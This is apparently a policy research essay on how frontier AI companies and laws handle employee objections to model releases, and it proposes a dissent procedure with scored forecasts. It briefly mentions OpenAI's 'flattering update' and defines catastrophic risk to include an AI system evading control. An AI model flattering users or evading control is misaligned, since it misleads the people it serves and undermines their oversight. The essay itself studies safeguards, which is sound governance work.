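Anthropic promises to share the final, unredacted report with at least 200 employees, and a lightly redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. Before July, all of those staff were supposed to get the full report. Anthropic made the change because the company is growing and some of the information is highly sensitive. Staff who get the redacted version may now have to judge an argument without seeing all the evidence. The promise covers only the finished report, so it doesn't guarantee that all 200 can object before the chief executive approves it.

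Outside reviewers have more definite rights. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic must arrange an outside review if a report covers models past its threshold for automated AI research and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need. It said in November that it had met the threshold, so its next heavily redacted report should need one. The trust can also require an outside review of any Risk Report, though that review may stay private. But Anthropic doesn't promise to show outside reviewers what its own staff wrote. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the Risk Reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

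By contrast, when staff report a breach of the policy, Anthropic must investigate. Staff can report anonymously and choose between recipients, at least one of whom does not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic must record each report and its findings. The board receives a quarterly summary that includes unfounded reports, and it is told immediately of any confirmed breach that creates a serious safety risk. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) points out that the published rules for this channel don't cover other kinds of misconduct, which fall under policies Anthropic had not made public.

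Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* lists an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and a channel for reporting breaches. Anthropic describes only the breach channel as anonymous. An evaluator who thinks the tests were weak but has no breach to report would have to use the forum.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers the evaluator's complaint. It applies to any good-faith concern that the company's technology could cause harm, and its examples include inadequate safeguards and gaps in launch procedures. Contractors and interns can use it too. OpenAI wants staff to begin with ordinary discussion, but they can go to the Compliance team or an anonymous hotline at any time. Compliance can reply to them through the hotline.

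Compliance then asks relevant experts whether the right people made the decision and had enough information. It can close the matter or take it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation. Compliance will tell the objector when the review is over, but it has no deadline and doesn't have to give reasons. People who report misconduct, by contrast, can expect an acknowledgement within two business days and normally an update within 30 days.

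OpenAI also asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether the people who made it meant well, reasoned soundly and debated it properly. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is reasonable up to a point, since a company that reopened every disputed decision would release very little. But well-meaning people can debate a decision at length and still make a serious mistake. Because Compliance checks how the decision was made, the evaluator would have a stronger case arguing that executives had not seen a particular result than that they had misjudged it.

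The policy also counts leaks and improper access to systems as misconduct, and OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it dismissed of violations of this kind. Staff may always report to outside authorities without telling the company, but the authorities the policy names are all public bodies, so a conversation with a private evaluator such as METR does not have this protection.

Transformer reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's channels for raising concerns ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. In its January policy, OpenAI puts Compliance in charge but doesn't explain how independent Compliance is of the legal team.

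### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Less is public about the other large developers. Google DeepMind's staff are covered by Google's code of conduct. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), the code lists several places to raise a concern, forbids retaliation and covers the extended workforce as well as employees. Meta's code of conduct refers to a whistleblowing policy, and the company runs an integrity line, but the July 2025 edition of *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* found only fragments of the policy. xAI had not published a policy but told the Future of Life Institute that it had one.

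*Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) rated Google, OpenAI and Anthropic about equally, and well above Meta and xAI. It assessed features such as anonymous two-way messaging and a choice of reporting channels. A company could score well on all of them without requiring anyone to respond to a dispute about risk.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, enacted in September 2025, gives some employees who raise concerns a right to updates on the company's response. It applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model above a certain computing threshold. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires these developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel for staff who work on the most serious risks. Every month, the company must tell the person who made a report how its investigation is going and what it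 has done. At least every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report.

Staff can use this channel if they believe in good faith that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an AI system acting without meaningful human supervision, or a system that evades control. The evaluator would probably not qualify, because she would have to believe that the model is dangerous, and a poor test leaves her unsure whether it is.

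An employee who objects to a deployment has a stronger case if the company skipped a test it had promised to run. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A framework that leaves more to the company's judgement is harder to violate. A company could legally bind itself to answer staff objections by writing that duty into its framework, but the legal risk gives its lawyers a reason to leave it out. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and uses a separate document to comply with SB 53, so failing to pass staff comments to the board would break its own policy but not necessarily the law.

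SB 53 also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable. If a company publishes a claim that its safeguards are adequate and an evaluator has disputed this in a memo, the state's attorney general could use the memo to show that executives had reason to doubt the claim. A careful written answer would help the company show that they had considered the objection honestly, so this provision does give companies a reason to answer objections.

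LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several weaknesses in the act. The act does not make clear which employees it covers, and it generally excludes contractors, even though companies often use them to test models. Staff need only good faith to use the internal channel, but if the company retaliates, they have a claim under the act only if they had "reasonable cause" for their belief. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large.

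An employee's own lawsuit is a bigger threat to the company. If she shows that her protected report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A dated written report makes her case much easier to prove.

### New York, Europe and Congress

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and adds no whistleblower protections for staff. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators removed the protections in the original bill. The law firm Davis Polk lists their absence among the main differences from California's act. Staff in New York can still use the state's general whistleblower law, which LawAI considers broader than California's general law because it covers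 contractors and reports of dangers that break no rule.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to covering plain disagreement. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include staff being able to challenge decisions about the most serious risks, and reporting channels that people use and that lead to action. But the code doesn't require anyone to answer a particular objection. METR (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI as signatories of the safety chapter, which the European AI Office was due to begin enforcing in August 2026. Meta declined to sign the code.

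The EU's whistleblower directive requires an answer, but only to reports of suspected breaches of certain EU laws. Companies with at least 50 workers must acknowledge a report within seven days. Within about three months, they must tell the person who made it what they are doing about it and why. This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring a reasoned reply. According to Longterm Wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protections*, from August 2026 the EU's AI Act extends protection to people who report breaches of that act.

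The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, so an evaluator in an Irish office could argue that inadequate tests breach the Act. The European appendix to OpenAI's policy would help her because it protects good-faith reports even when it is uncertain whether a practice is legal. A colleague in San Francisco with the same evidence would probably have to rely on SB 53 and show a much more serious problem.

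No US federal law specifically protects whistleblowers at AI companies. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report a breach of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. This would cover some disputes about safeguards, but not a general doubt about the quality of a test. If the bill passed, its effect would depend heavily on enforcement. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that state and federal whistleblower protections have existed for decades with very uneven results.

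### What a written warning does in court

In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery. Discovery covers emails and chat messages as well as formal memos, and a company must preserve them once it expects a lawsuit.

An internal warning can affect both whether a company loses a lawsuit and how much it pays. California courts can award punitive damages against a company for consciously disregarding people's safety, but only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the conduct or approved it. A plaintiff may struggle to prove that anyone senior knew about a danger if an evaluator shared her doubts only with her team. If the company's dissent channel works as intended and her memo reaches the chief executive, the plaintiff can show the jury dated evidence that the chief executive was warned.

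Sending an objection to a lawyer offers less protection than many employees assume. Legal privilege covers confidential requests for legal advice but not the underlying facts, and copying a lawyer on a safety memo doesn't make it privileged. The privilege belongs to the company, so an employee who wrote the memo can't waive it when she needs the memo to defend herself. The company may also have to waive the privilege to prove that it considered her objection carefully.

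### Directors and the Boeing case

Delaware law, which applies to both Anthropic and OpenAI, gives directors a separate reason to want to see objections. Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. They must show that the directors acted in bad faith, either by making no real effort to set up a system for learning about important risks or by consciously ignoring the warnings ("red flags") it produced. Such cases are hard to win. A director who reads an objection, asks questions and honestly reaches the wrong conclusion is not liable for ignoring it.

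Boeing's shareholders got further in suing directors than most shareholders do. Two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Delaware judge Morgan Zurn allowed a case against the directors to proceed. At that stage she had to assume that the shareholders' allegations were true. They alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that managers had no procedure for passing employees' safety complaints to the board, and that the directors had treated the first crash mainly as a legal and public relations problem while the aircraft kept flying.

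The directors settled the lawsuit for $237.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. Boeing also agreed to appoint an ombudsperson to hear concerns from employees who certify aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. But in February 2024, an expert panel told the agency that managers could still retaliate against these employees through decisions about pay and furloughs.

Much of the shareholders' case rested on what was missing from the board's records. Directors therefore can't protect themselves simply by receiving no bad news, because a court may infer that they never asked for any. SB 53 also requires companies to send directors certain reports every quarter, and it may make some safety objections stronger red flags. Delaware judges have been reluctant to hold directors liable for misjudging ordinary business risks, but under SB 53, an objection that the company is violating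 its own framework is a warning that it may be breaking the law.

The penalty for ignoring a warning may still be too small. In the earlier worked example, a personal penalty for ignoring a written warning lowered the executive's threshold for delay from one in three to one in five. If an insurer paid that penalty, the threshold would stay at one in three. Insurers paid the entire Boeing settlement, although the directors also suffered years of litigation and bad publicity.

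### Reasons not to write things down

Managers below the board have more to gain from keeping objections out of the files. In March 2025, Delaware narrowed the records that shareholders can demand before they sue. Shareholders can now normally get only formal documents, such as minutes and papers prepared for the board, so they can get an objection in a board paper more easily than the same objection in an email between engineers. A manager who worries about lawsuits has a reason to settle the dispute before it reaches the board, or to describe it blandly.

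Google trained staff to include lawyers in sensitive conversations and let many internal chats delete themselves after a day. In a 2023 competition case, a judge told jurors they could assume the missing chats would have hurt Google. In another case the following year, Judge Amit Mehta wrote that he was taken aback by how hard the company had tried to avoid leaving a paper trail. An AI company's lawyers could give evaluators similar advice. If an evaluator writes "we may want to look at this further" when she means "this test was inadequate", the company is safer in court, but its chief executive is unlikely to learn about the problem.

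Congress dealt with a similar problem in medicine through a 2005 law. Hospitals can send reports of errors to specialised safety organisations, and plaintiffs generally can't use those reports in malpractice cases. AI companies have no comparable protection. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law, but a plaintiff could still demand them from the company. Protecting written objections to AI releases in the same way as hospital reports would make it safer for employees to write candidly, but it would also remove much of the legal risk that gives executives a reason to act on a written warning.

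The table leaves out New York's act and the Senate bill, because neither requires a channel for objections.

| Rule | Who may object | Who must read or receive it | Who must answer | Who can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: comments on a Risk Report | Staff whom the company consults | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, then the board and the trust | Nobody | Anthropic; outside reviewers can publish their own criticism |
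| Anthropic: reports of a breach | Staff, by name or anonymously | The chosen recipient; the board gets a quarterly summary | Anthropic must investigate and record its findings | Anthropic, which may give public notice of a serious confirmed breach |
| OpenAI: safety concerns | Anyone who works for the company, including contractors | Compliance and relevant experts; senior leaders or a board committee if Compliance escalates | Compliance, but only to say that its review is over | OpenAI; staff may report to public authorities |
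| SB 53: internal channel | Staff responsible for the most serious risks | The company's investigators; officers and directors every quarter | The company, every month | The attorney general, who must publish anonymous totals on the reports his office reviews from 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Staff of companies that signed | Not specified | Nobody in particular | Not specified |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others | An impartial person or department | That person or department, within about three months and with reasons | The objector, in limited cases such as imminent danger |

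## What an AI company should adopt

Since 2024, former employees, campaigners and researchers have proposed better ways for AI companies to handle staff objections. Most of these proposals concern who may speak and to whom, and few cover what should happen to a release while an objection is unresolved.

### Existing proposals

In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks and to create a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. In return, they agreed that staff should use this process before going public, once it existed.

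The letter grew out of a dispute about shares. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* recounts that Kokotajlo left OpenAI without signing a promise not to criticise it, which put at risk shares worth nearly $2 million, about 85% of his family's wealth. After press coverage in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares and would drop the clause from its standard exit agreements. In October 2024, it published its policy on raising concerns. OpenAI dropped the clause before the letter appeared, so the press coverage probably did more to bring about that change than the letter did.

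AIWI now campaigns for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and then figures on how well their whistleblowing systems work. Korbak and colleagues, the researchers OpenAI dismissed, made a narrower request that the company set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic. He wants AI companies to copy nuclear plants' layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not outgrow its ability to manage them. That same week it shelved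 the launch of an Astra model that had failed its safety tests. So OpenAI can stop a launch when a test fails, but a recorded objection is for the harder case where the model passes and somebody thinks the test was poor.

Academic work mostly treats dissent as a side issue. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists documenting and checking the reasons for a deployment among the field's challenges. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI 25% for its "speak-up culture" because the company's framework mentions a policy on raising concerns but doesn't guarantee anonymity or protection from retaliation. The policy itself offers an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation, so the low score reflects the framework's wording more than the company's practice.

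The closest thing to a proposal for recorded dissent is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote it after consulting 23 experts. They ask companies to state, in the report that accompanies a model, what results would prove their conclusions wrong, how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment, and whether there were notable disagreements about what the results meant. In their sample text for an imaginary company, three of eight staff object, an outside panel rules within three days, and the company briefs its chief executive and informs government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. The sample shows that a record of disagreement can be short, but nobody has yet shown that such records change decisions.

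### Who may object, and under what name

A company should probably assign a few reviewers to each release and also accept objections from anyone else, including contractors. The reviewers would have to sign off or refuse with reasons. An assigned reviewer can't keep quiet without being noticed, which matters if fear is the main reason people don't object. Accepting objections from everyone else would allow the company to hear from people who know something the reviewers don't. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have filed about five times as many non-concurrences as objections to settled positions. Being asked to sign may prompt objections, but the difference may also arise because non-concurrence is simpler and comes earlier.

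Managers could choose agreeable reviewers, so the job should rotate. An open dissent channel also needs publicity. The US Agency for International Development created one in 2011, and Donald Steinberg, who helped set it up, told POGO that he remembered only one use of it by the time he left in 2013. He regretted leaving it out of staff training. After the announcement, however, more staff wrote directly to his office, so a channel can encourage objections that don't appear in its usage figures.

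Anonymity is harder to arrange. NASA has a safety reporting system in which staff mail their concerns to a contractor, who removes identifying details. An investigator who works out who wrote a report must withdraw from the case. Staff used the system at least 808 times in its first 33 years. But such a system would hardly keep anyone anonymous in a small AI evaluation team.

As a reasonable compromise, the objector could give her name to one coordinator outside the release team and appear to everyone else under a fixed pseudonym. The coordinator can pass questions back and forth, and the company can still track how often each objector proves right. Since colleagues may guess who she is, somebody outside her management chain should check her pay, ratings and assignments six and twelve months later. The check should cover assignments because exclusion from projects is easy to hide. Raymond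 Gallucci, an NRC scientist who had filed three objections, wrote that he was then left off projects on which he was the agency's expert.

### Who has to answer

The objection form should separate an objector's technical claims, which need a ruling, from their views about acceptable risk, which need only a reasoned reply from whoever is accepting the risk.

If the chief executive approved the release, he can't credibly make the final decision on an objection to it, and a panel of his subordinates may not feel free to contradict him. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes that, for systems used inside a company, a staff team report to an independent board that has the final say. This would be more independent, but it would let the chief executive blame the board, and the company would need board members with technical skill who are available at short notice.

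A mixed arrangement looks better. A panel of three people from outside the release team, one of them from a list the objector supplies, would rule on the technical claim. The chief executive would still decide on the release and sign the decision, but would need a named director's agreement to reject the panel's finding, a rule like the Energy Department's. The objector could appeal to a board committee.

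The criteria for bringing a dissent to a panel should be broad. The Food and Drug Administration's drug centre has more than 5,000 staff, but its ombudsman received only two requests for a panel between about 2011 and 2020. Neither met the criteria, so no panel sat.

### How long a release should wait

Older dissent channels are too slow for AI deployment decisions. POGO found that most of the NRC's formal cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, against a target of 120. Two NASA cases took four to seven months.

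Ten working days is a more realistic limit. The coordinator would spend one day sorting the objection, the panel five days examining it and the chief executive two days answering, with two days left for an appeal. The NRC's recent trials of a faster process suggest this pace is possible for narrow disputes. The panel should be able to ask the board for more time, since a rushed ruling may be worthless. In a 2018 survey, most NRC objectors cared more about whether the process worked than about how fast it was.

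For a model on the company's own servers, it seems right to follow NASA's practice and hold the release during those ten days unless an executive accepts the risk in writing, and to send the board a copy of the signed statement. If the company plans to publish the model's weights, it should wait for the ruling even if an executive accepts the risk, because it can't take the weights back.

Under the theory section's invented figures, candid staff object to about one release in five. A company with 12 releases a year would then face two or three holds, which would add less than five weeks of delay in total. If staff objected routinely, to 72% of releases, the delay would total about 17 weeks. Reviewers who receive test results early could file while other launch work continues, which would shorten the delay in both cases.

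*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) goes further. It proposes rules for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches humans in all cognitive areas. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, much as Toyota workers can stop a production line. The person might have to justify the halt within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that someone could use this power for sabotage, and suggests letting staff request a pause instead. An immediate halt makes sense when a model may be escaping control, but it is too drastic for a dispute about test quality.

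### Who else sees the record

The board should receive the objection and the answer before the release. Outside evaluators should be able to read both and question the objector, because METR's questions twice exposed weaknesses that Anthropic's internal review had missed. Every extra reader makes a leak more likely. Staff also need written rules on what they may tell each outside body and whom to ask when unsure.

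Sharing objections with regulators is more difficult, because managers will discourage objections if an agency blocks releases over them. A company could send regulators a quarterly summary, provide the full file on request, and notify them immediately when an objection concerns a catastrophic risk.

The company could include a short, unsigned summary of any unresolved objection in the public report that accompanies the model, and publish the outcome six months later. It could also publish annual counts of objections, which should include releases that drew none. POGO recommends annual figures on the use of dissent channels, with summaries of concerns and their resolution, and separate figures on retaliation complaints.

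Some objections will describe how to get around a safeguard or make a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues suggest leaving such details out of the public report, showing them to an independent body and publishing that body's statement. The same method would work for trade secrets. Somebody outside the release team should decide what to withhold, because the team could easily call a passage sensitive when it is only embarrassing.

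### A worked objection

Suppose a company tests a new model on 100 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each. The model solves 30. The company's framework requires stronger safeguards if a model solves 50. An evaluator suspects that the model would do much better with 100 attempts per task, which a determined attacker could easily make. A full rerun would take months, but the release is three weeks away. She files an objection on 1 March, and the chief executive has to fill in the other half of the form.

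| | Evaluator | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Ten attempts are too few, so the result understates the danger | Ten attempts are few, but more would not bring the model to 50 |
| Evidence | With 100 attempts, the model solved four of ten tasks it had failed | She chose tasks that the model had nearly solved |
| Prediction: by 1 September, a full rerun will show at least 50 tasks solved | 70% | 30% |
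| What would change my mind | At most one success in ten failed tasks drawn at random | Five or more successes in the same draw |
| Proposed action | Wait for the full rerun | Release to existing business customers; restrict hacking-related uses if the rerun reaches 50 |

The last two rows are especially useful because they show that both sides have named a check that could change their minds, and that it takes two days. The panel orders the check, and the model solves three of the ten tasks. It would need to solve 20 of the 70 tasks it had failed, or 29%, to reach 50, so the result leaves the question open. The panel rules that the original test was inadequate and that the company must finish the rerun whether or not it releases. The chief executive accepts the ruling, signs the limited release and sends the file to the board.

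The prediction is about a test result rather than actual harm. If the company had delayed the release, there would have been no harm to observe, and even after a release much misuse goes unnoticed.

In August the rerun shows 54 tasks solved. The evaluator's Brier score is 0.18 and the chief executive's is 0.98, where lower is better. The company restricts hacking-related uses, as the chief executive had promised. The evaluator was right about the test, but that doesn't make the limited release a mistake. To judge the release decision, the company could ask a reviewer who doesn't know the August result to assess both arguments as they stood in March.

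One such result is weak evidence, since someone who says 70% should be wrong three times in ten. Ten disputes with the same forecasts would be stronger evidence. The chance that at least six of the ten predicted events happen would be about 85% if the evaluator's 70% were accurate, and about 5% if the executive's 30% were accurate.

### What scoring can and cannot do

The Brier score rewards an evaluator for reporting her true confidence. If she believes the chance is *q* but writes *p*, her expected score is 2[*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²], which is lowest, and so best, when *p* equals *q*.

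This makes self-protective objections less attractive. Suppose someone objects to most releases and her predictions come true 12.5% of the time. If she writes 70% each time to make her warnings look serious, her score will average 0.88. If she writes 12.5%, it will average 0.22, but her recorded warning will be mild, below the 20% at which the executive in the theory section should delay. He can then release without looking reckless later, and the warning will do little to protect her.

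The company should compare the two sides on the same prediction and never rank objectors by their raw scores. An evaluator who gives each of her predictions a 31% chance, and sees 31% of them come true, will average 0.43. That looks worse than the 0.22 of a routine objector who is just as honest about the odds, but only because her questions were more uncertain. The company should also keep scores out of pay decisions, or people with real but uncertain doubts will not voice them. Staff must be able to object without a forecast, since some, like the testers of OpenAI's flattering update, have no number to give.

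Scoring is almost useless for rare catastrophes. Suppose the evaluator thinks a release has a 1% chance of causing one and the executive thinks 0.1%. If a catastrophe would be 500 times as bad as a delay, the company should delay when the chance is above 0.2%, so the decision depends on whose estimate is right. When nothing happens, the evaluator scores 0.0002 and the executive 0.000002, too small a gap to influence anyone. Even 100 releases without a catastrophe wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the probability of that is 37% on the evaluator's estimate and 90% on the executive's.

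Predictions about less serious events, such as how often outsiders get past a safeguard, help only as far as the two sides agree on what those events imply about the catastrophe, which is often what they disagree about.

### The case against

The worry that people will file too many dissents is the least convincing one. Government channels have mostly received too few. The drug centre, for example, had two requests in nine years. Filings could surge after a scandal in which investigators punished people for staying silent, and the forecasts are partly meant for that situation.

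Leaks are a more serious risk. The State Department's messages on Syria and the travel ban leaked, so a formal channel can't be relied on to keep disputes private. Still, Hilton and colleagues accepted that staff should begin with an internal process if an adequate one exists, and a company without one has a weaker argument for expecting staff to stay silent. A technical objection may also be less likely to leak, because it might have only ten readers, while those messages had dozens of signers or more.

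Company lawyers will object most strongly to the legal exposure, and their concern is valid. After a disaster, a jury may see that the chief executive overruled a warning that put the danger at 70%, and even a careful answer to that warning might not protect him. But the same legal risk is part of what makes him take the warning seriously.

A channel that nobody heeds could also give false comfort, which is the hardest problem to design away.

 

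The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that Robinson blames OpenAI's culture rather than a missing rule. If he is right, a new form won't fix the problem. A 2013 study for the NRC, cited by POGO, likewise found that leaders' commitment was arguably the most important factor in making dissent procedures work. A formal channel may therefore work best under leaders who already welcome disagreement and have less need of one.

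A company can at least decide in advance what would count as failure of its dissent channel. For example, if over two years the objectors' forecasts are more accurate than the executives', and no release changes in response to an objection, the board should stop counting the channel as a safeguard and tell the public so.

### How well the evidence supports each part

None of these features has been trialed at an AI company. Some have decent supporting evidence from other settings. Others are more speculative but seem worth trying because they require few resources or are easy to reverse.

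| Feature | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| An answer before the decision, not after it | Experiments on accountability; slow rulings at the NRC | Supported |
| A ruling on technical claims | More identifiable changes at agencies that rule, though they also handle easier questions | Supported, with that doubt |
| An outside reader who can ask questions | METR's reviews of Anthropic | Supported by a few cases at one company |
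| Protection that covers assignments as well as pay | Objectors' own accounts and surveys | The need is well supported; the remedy is a bet |
| A ten-day limit and a hold on the release | NASA's practice and two short NRC trials | Reasonable bet |
| Scored forecasts from both sides | The mathematics of scoring and a forecasting tournament with no careers at stake | Reasonable bet for test results; little use for rare catastrophes |
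| Public summaries of unresolved objections | Mixed evidence from the Federal Reserve; drug reviews that insurers could read | Reasonable bet |

A company that wants to start small could require a written answer before each release and let one outside evaluator read the file. Neither step needs a new law or a change to the board. The company could also start scoring forecasts, sharing them only with the coordinator and the board until there are enough to judge whether anyone's warnings deserve more weight.
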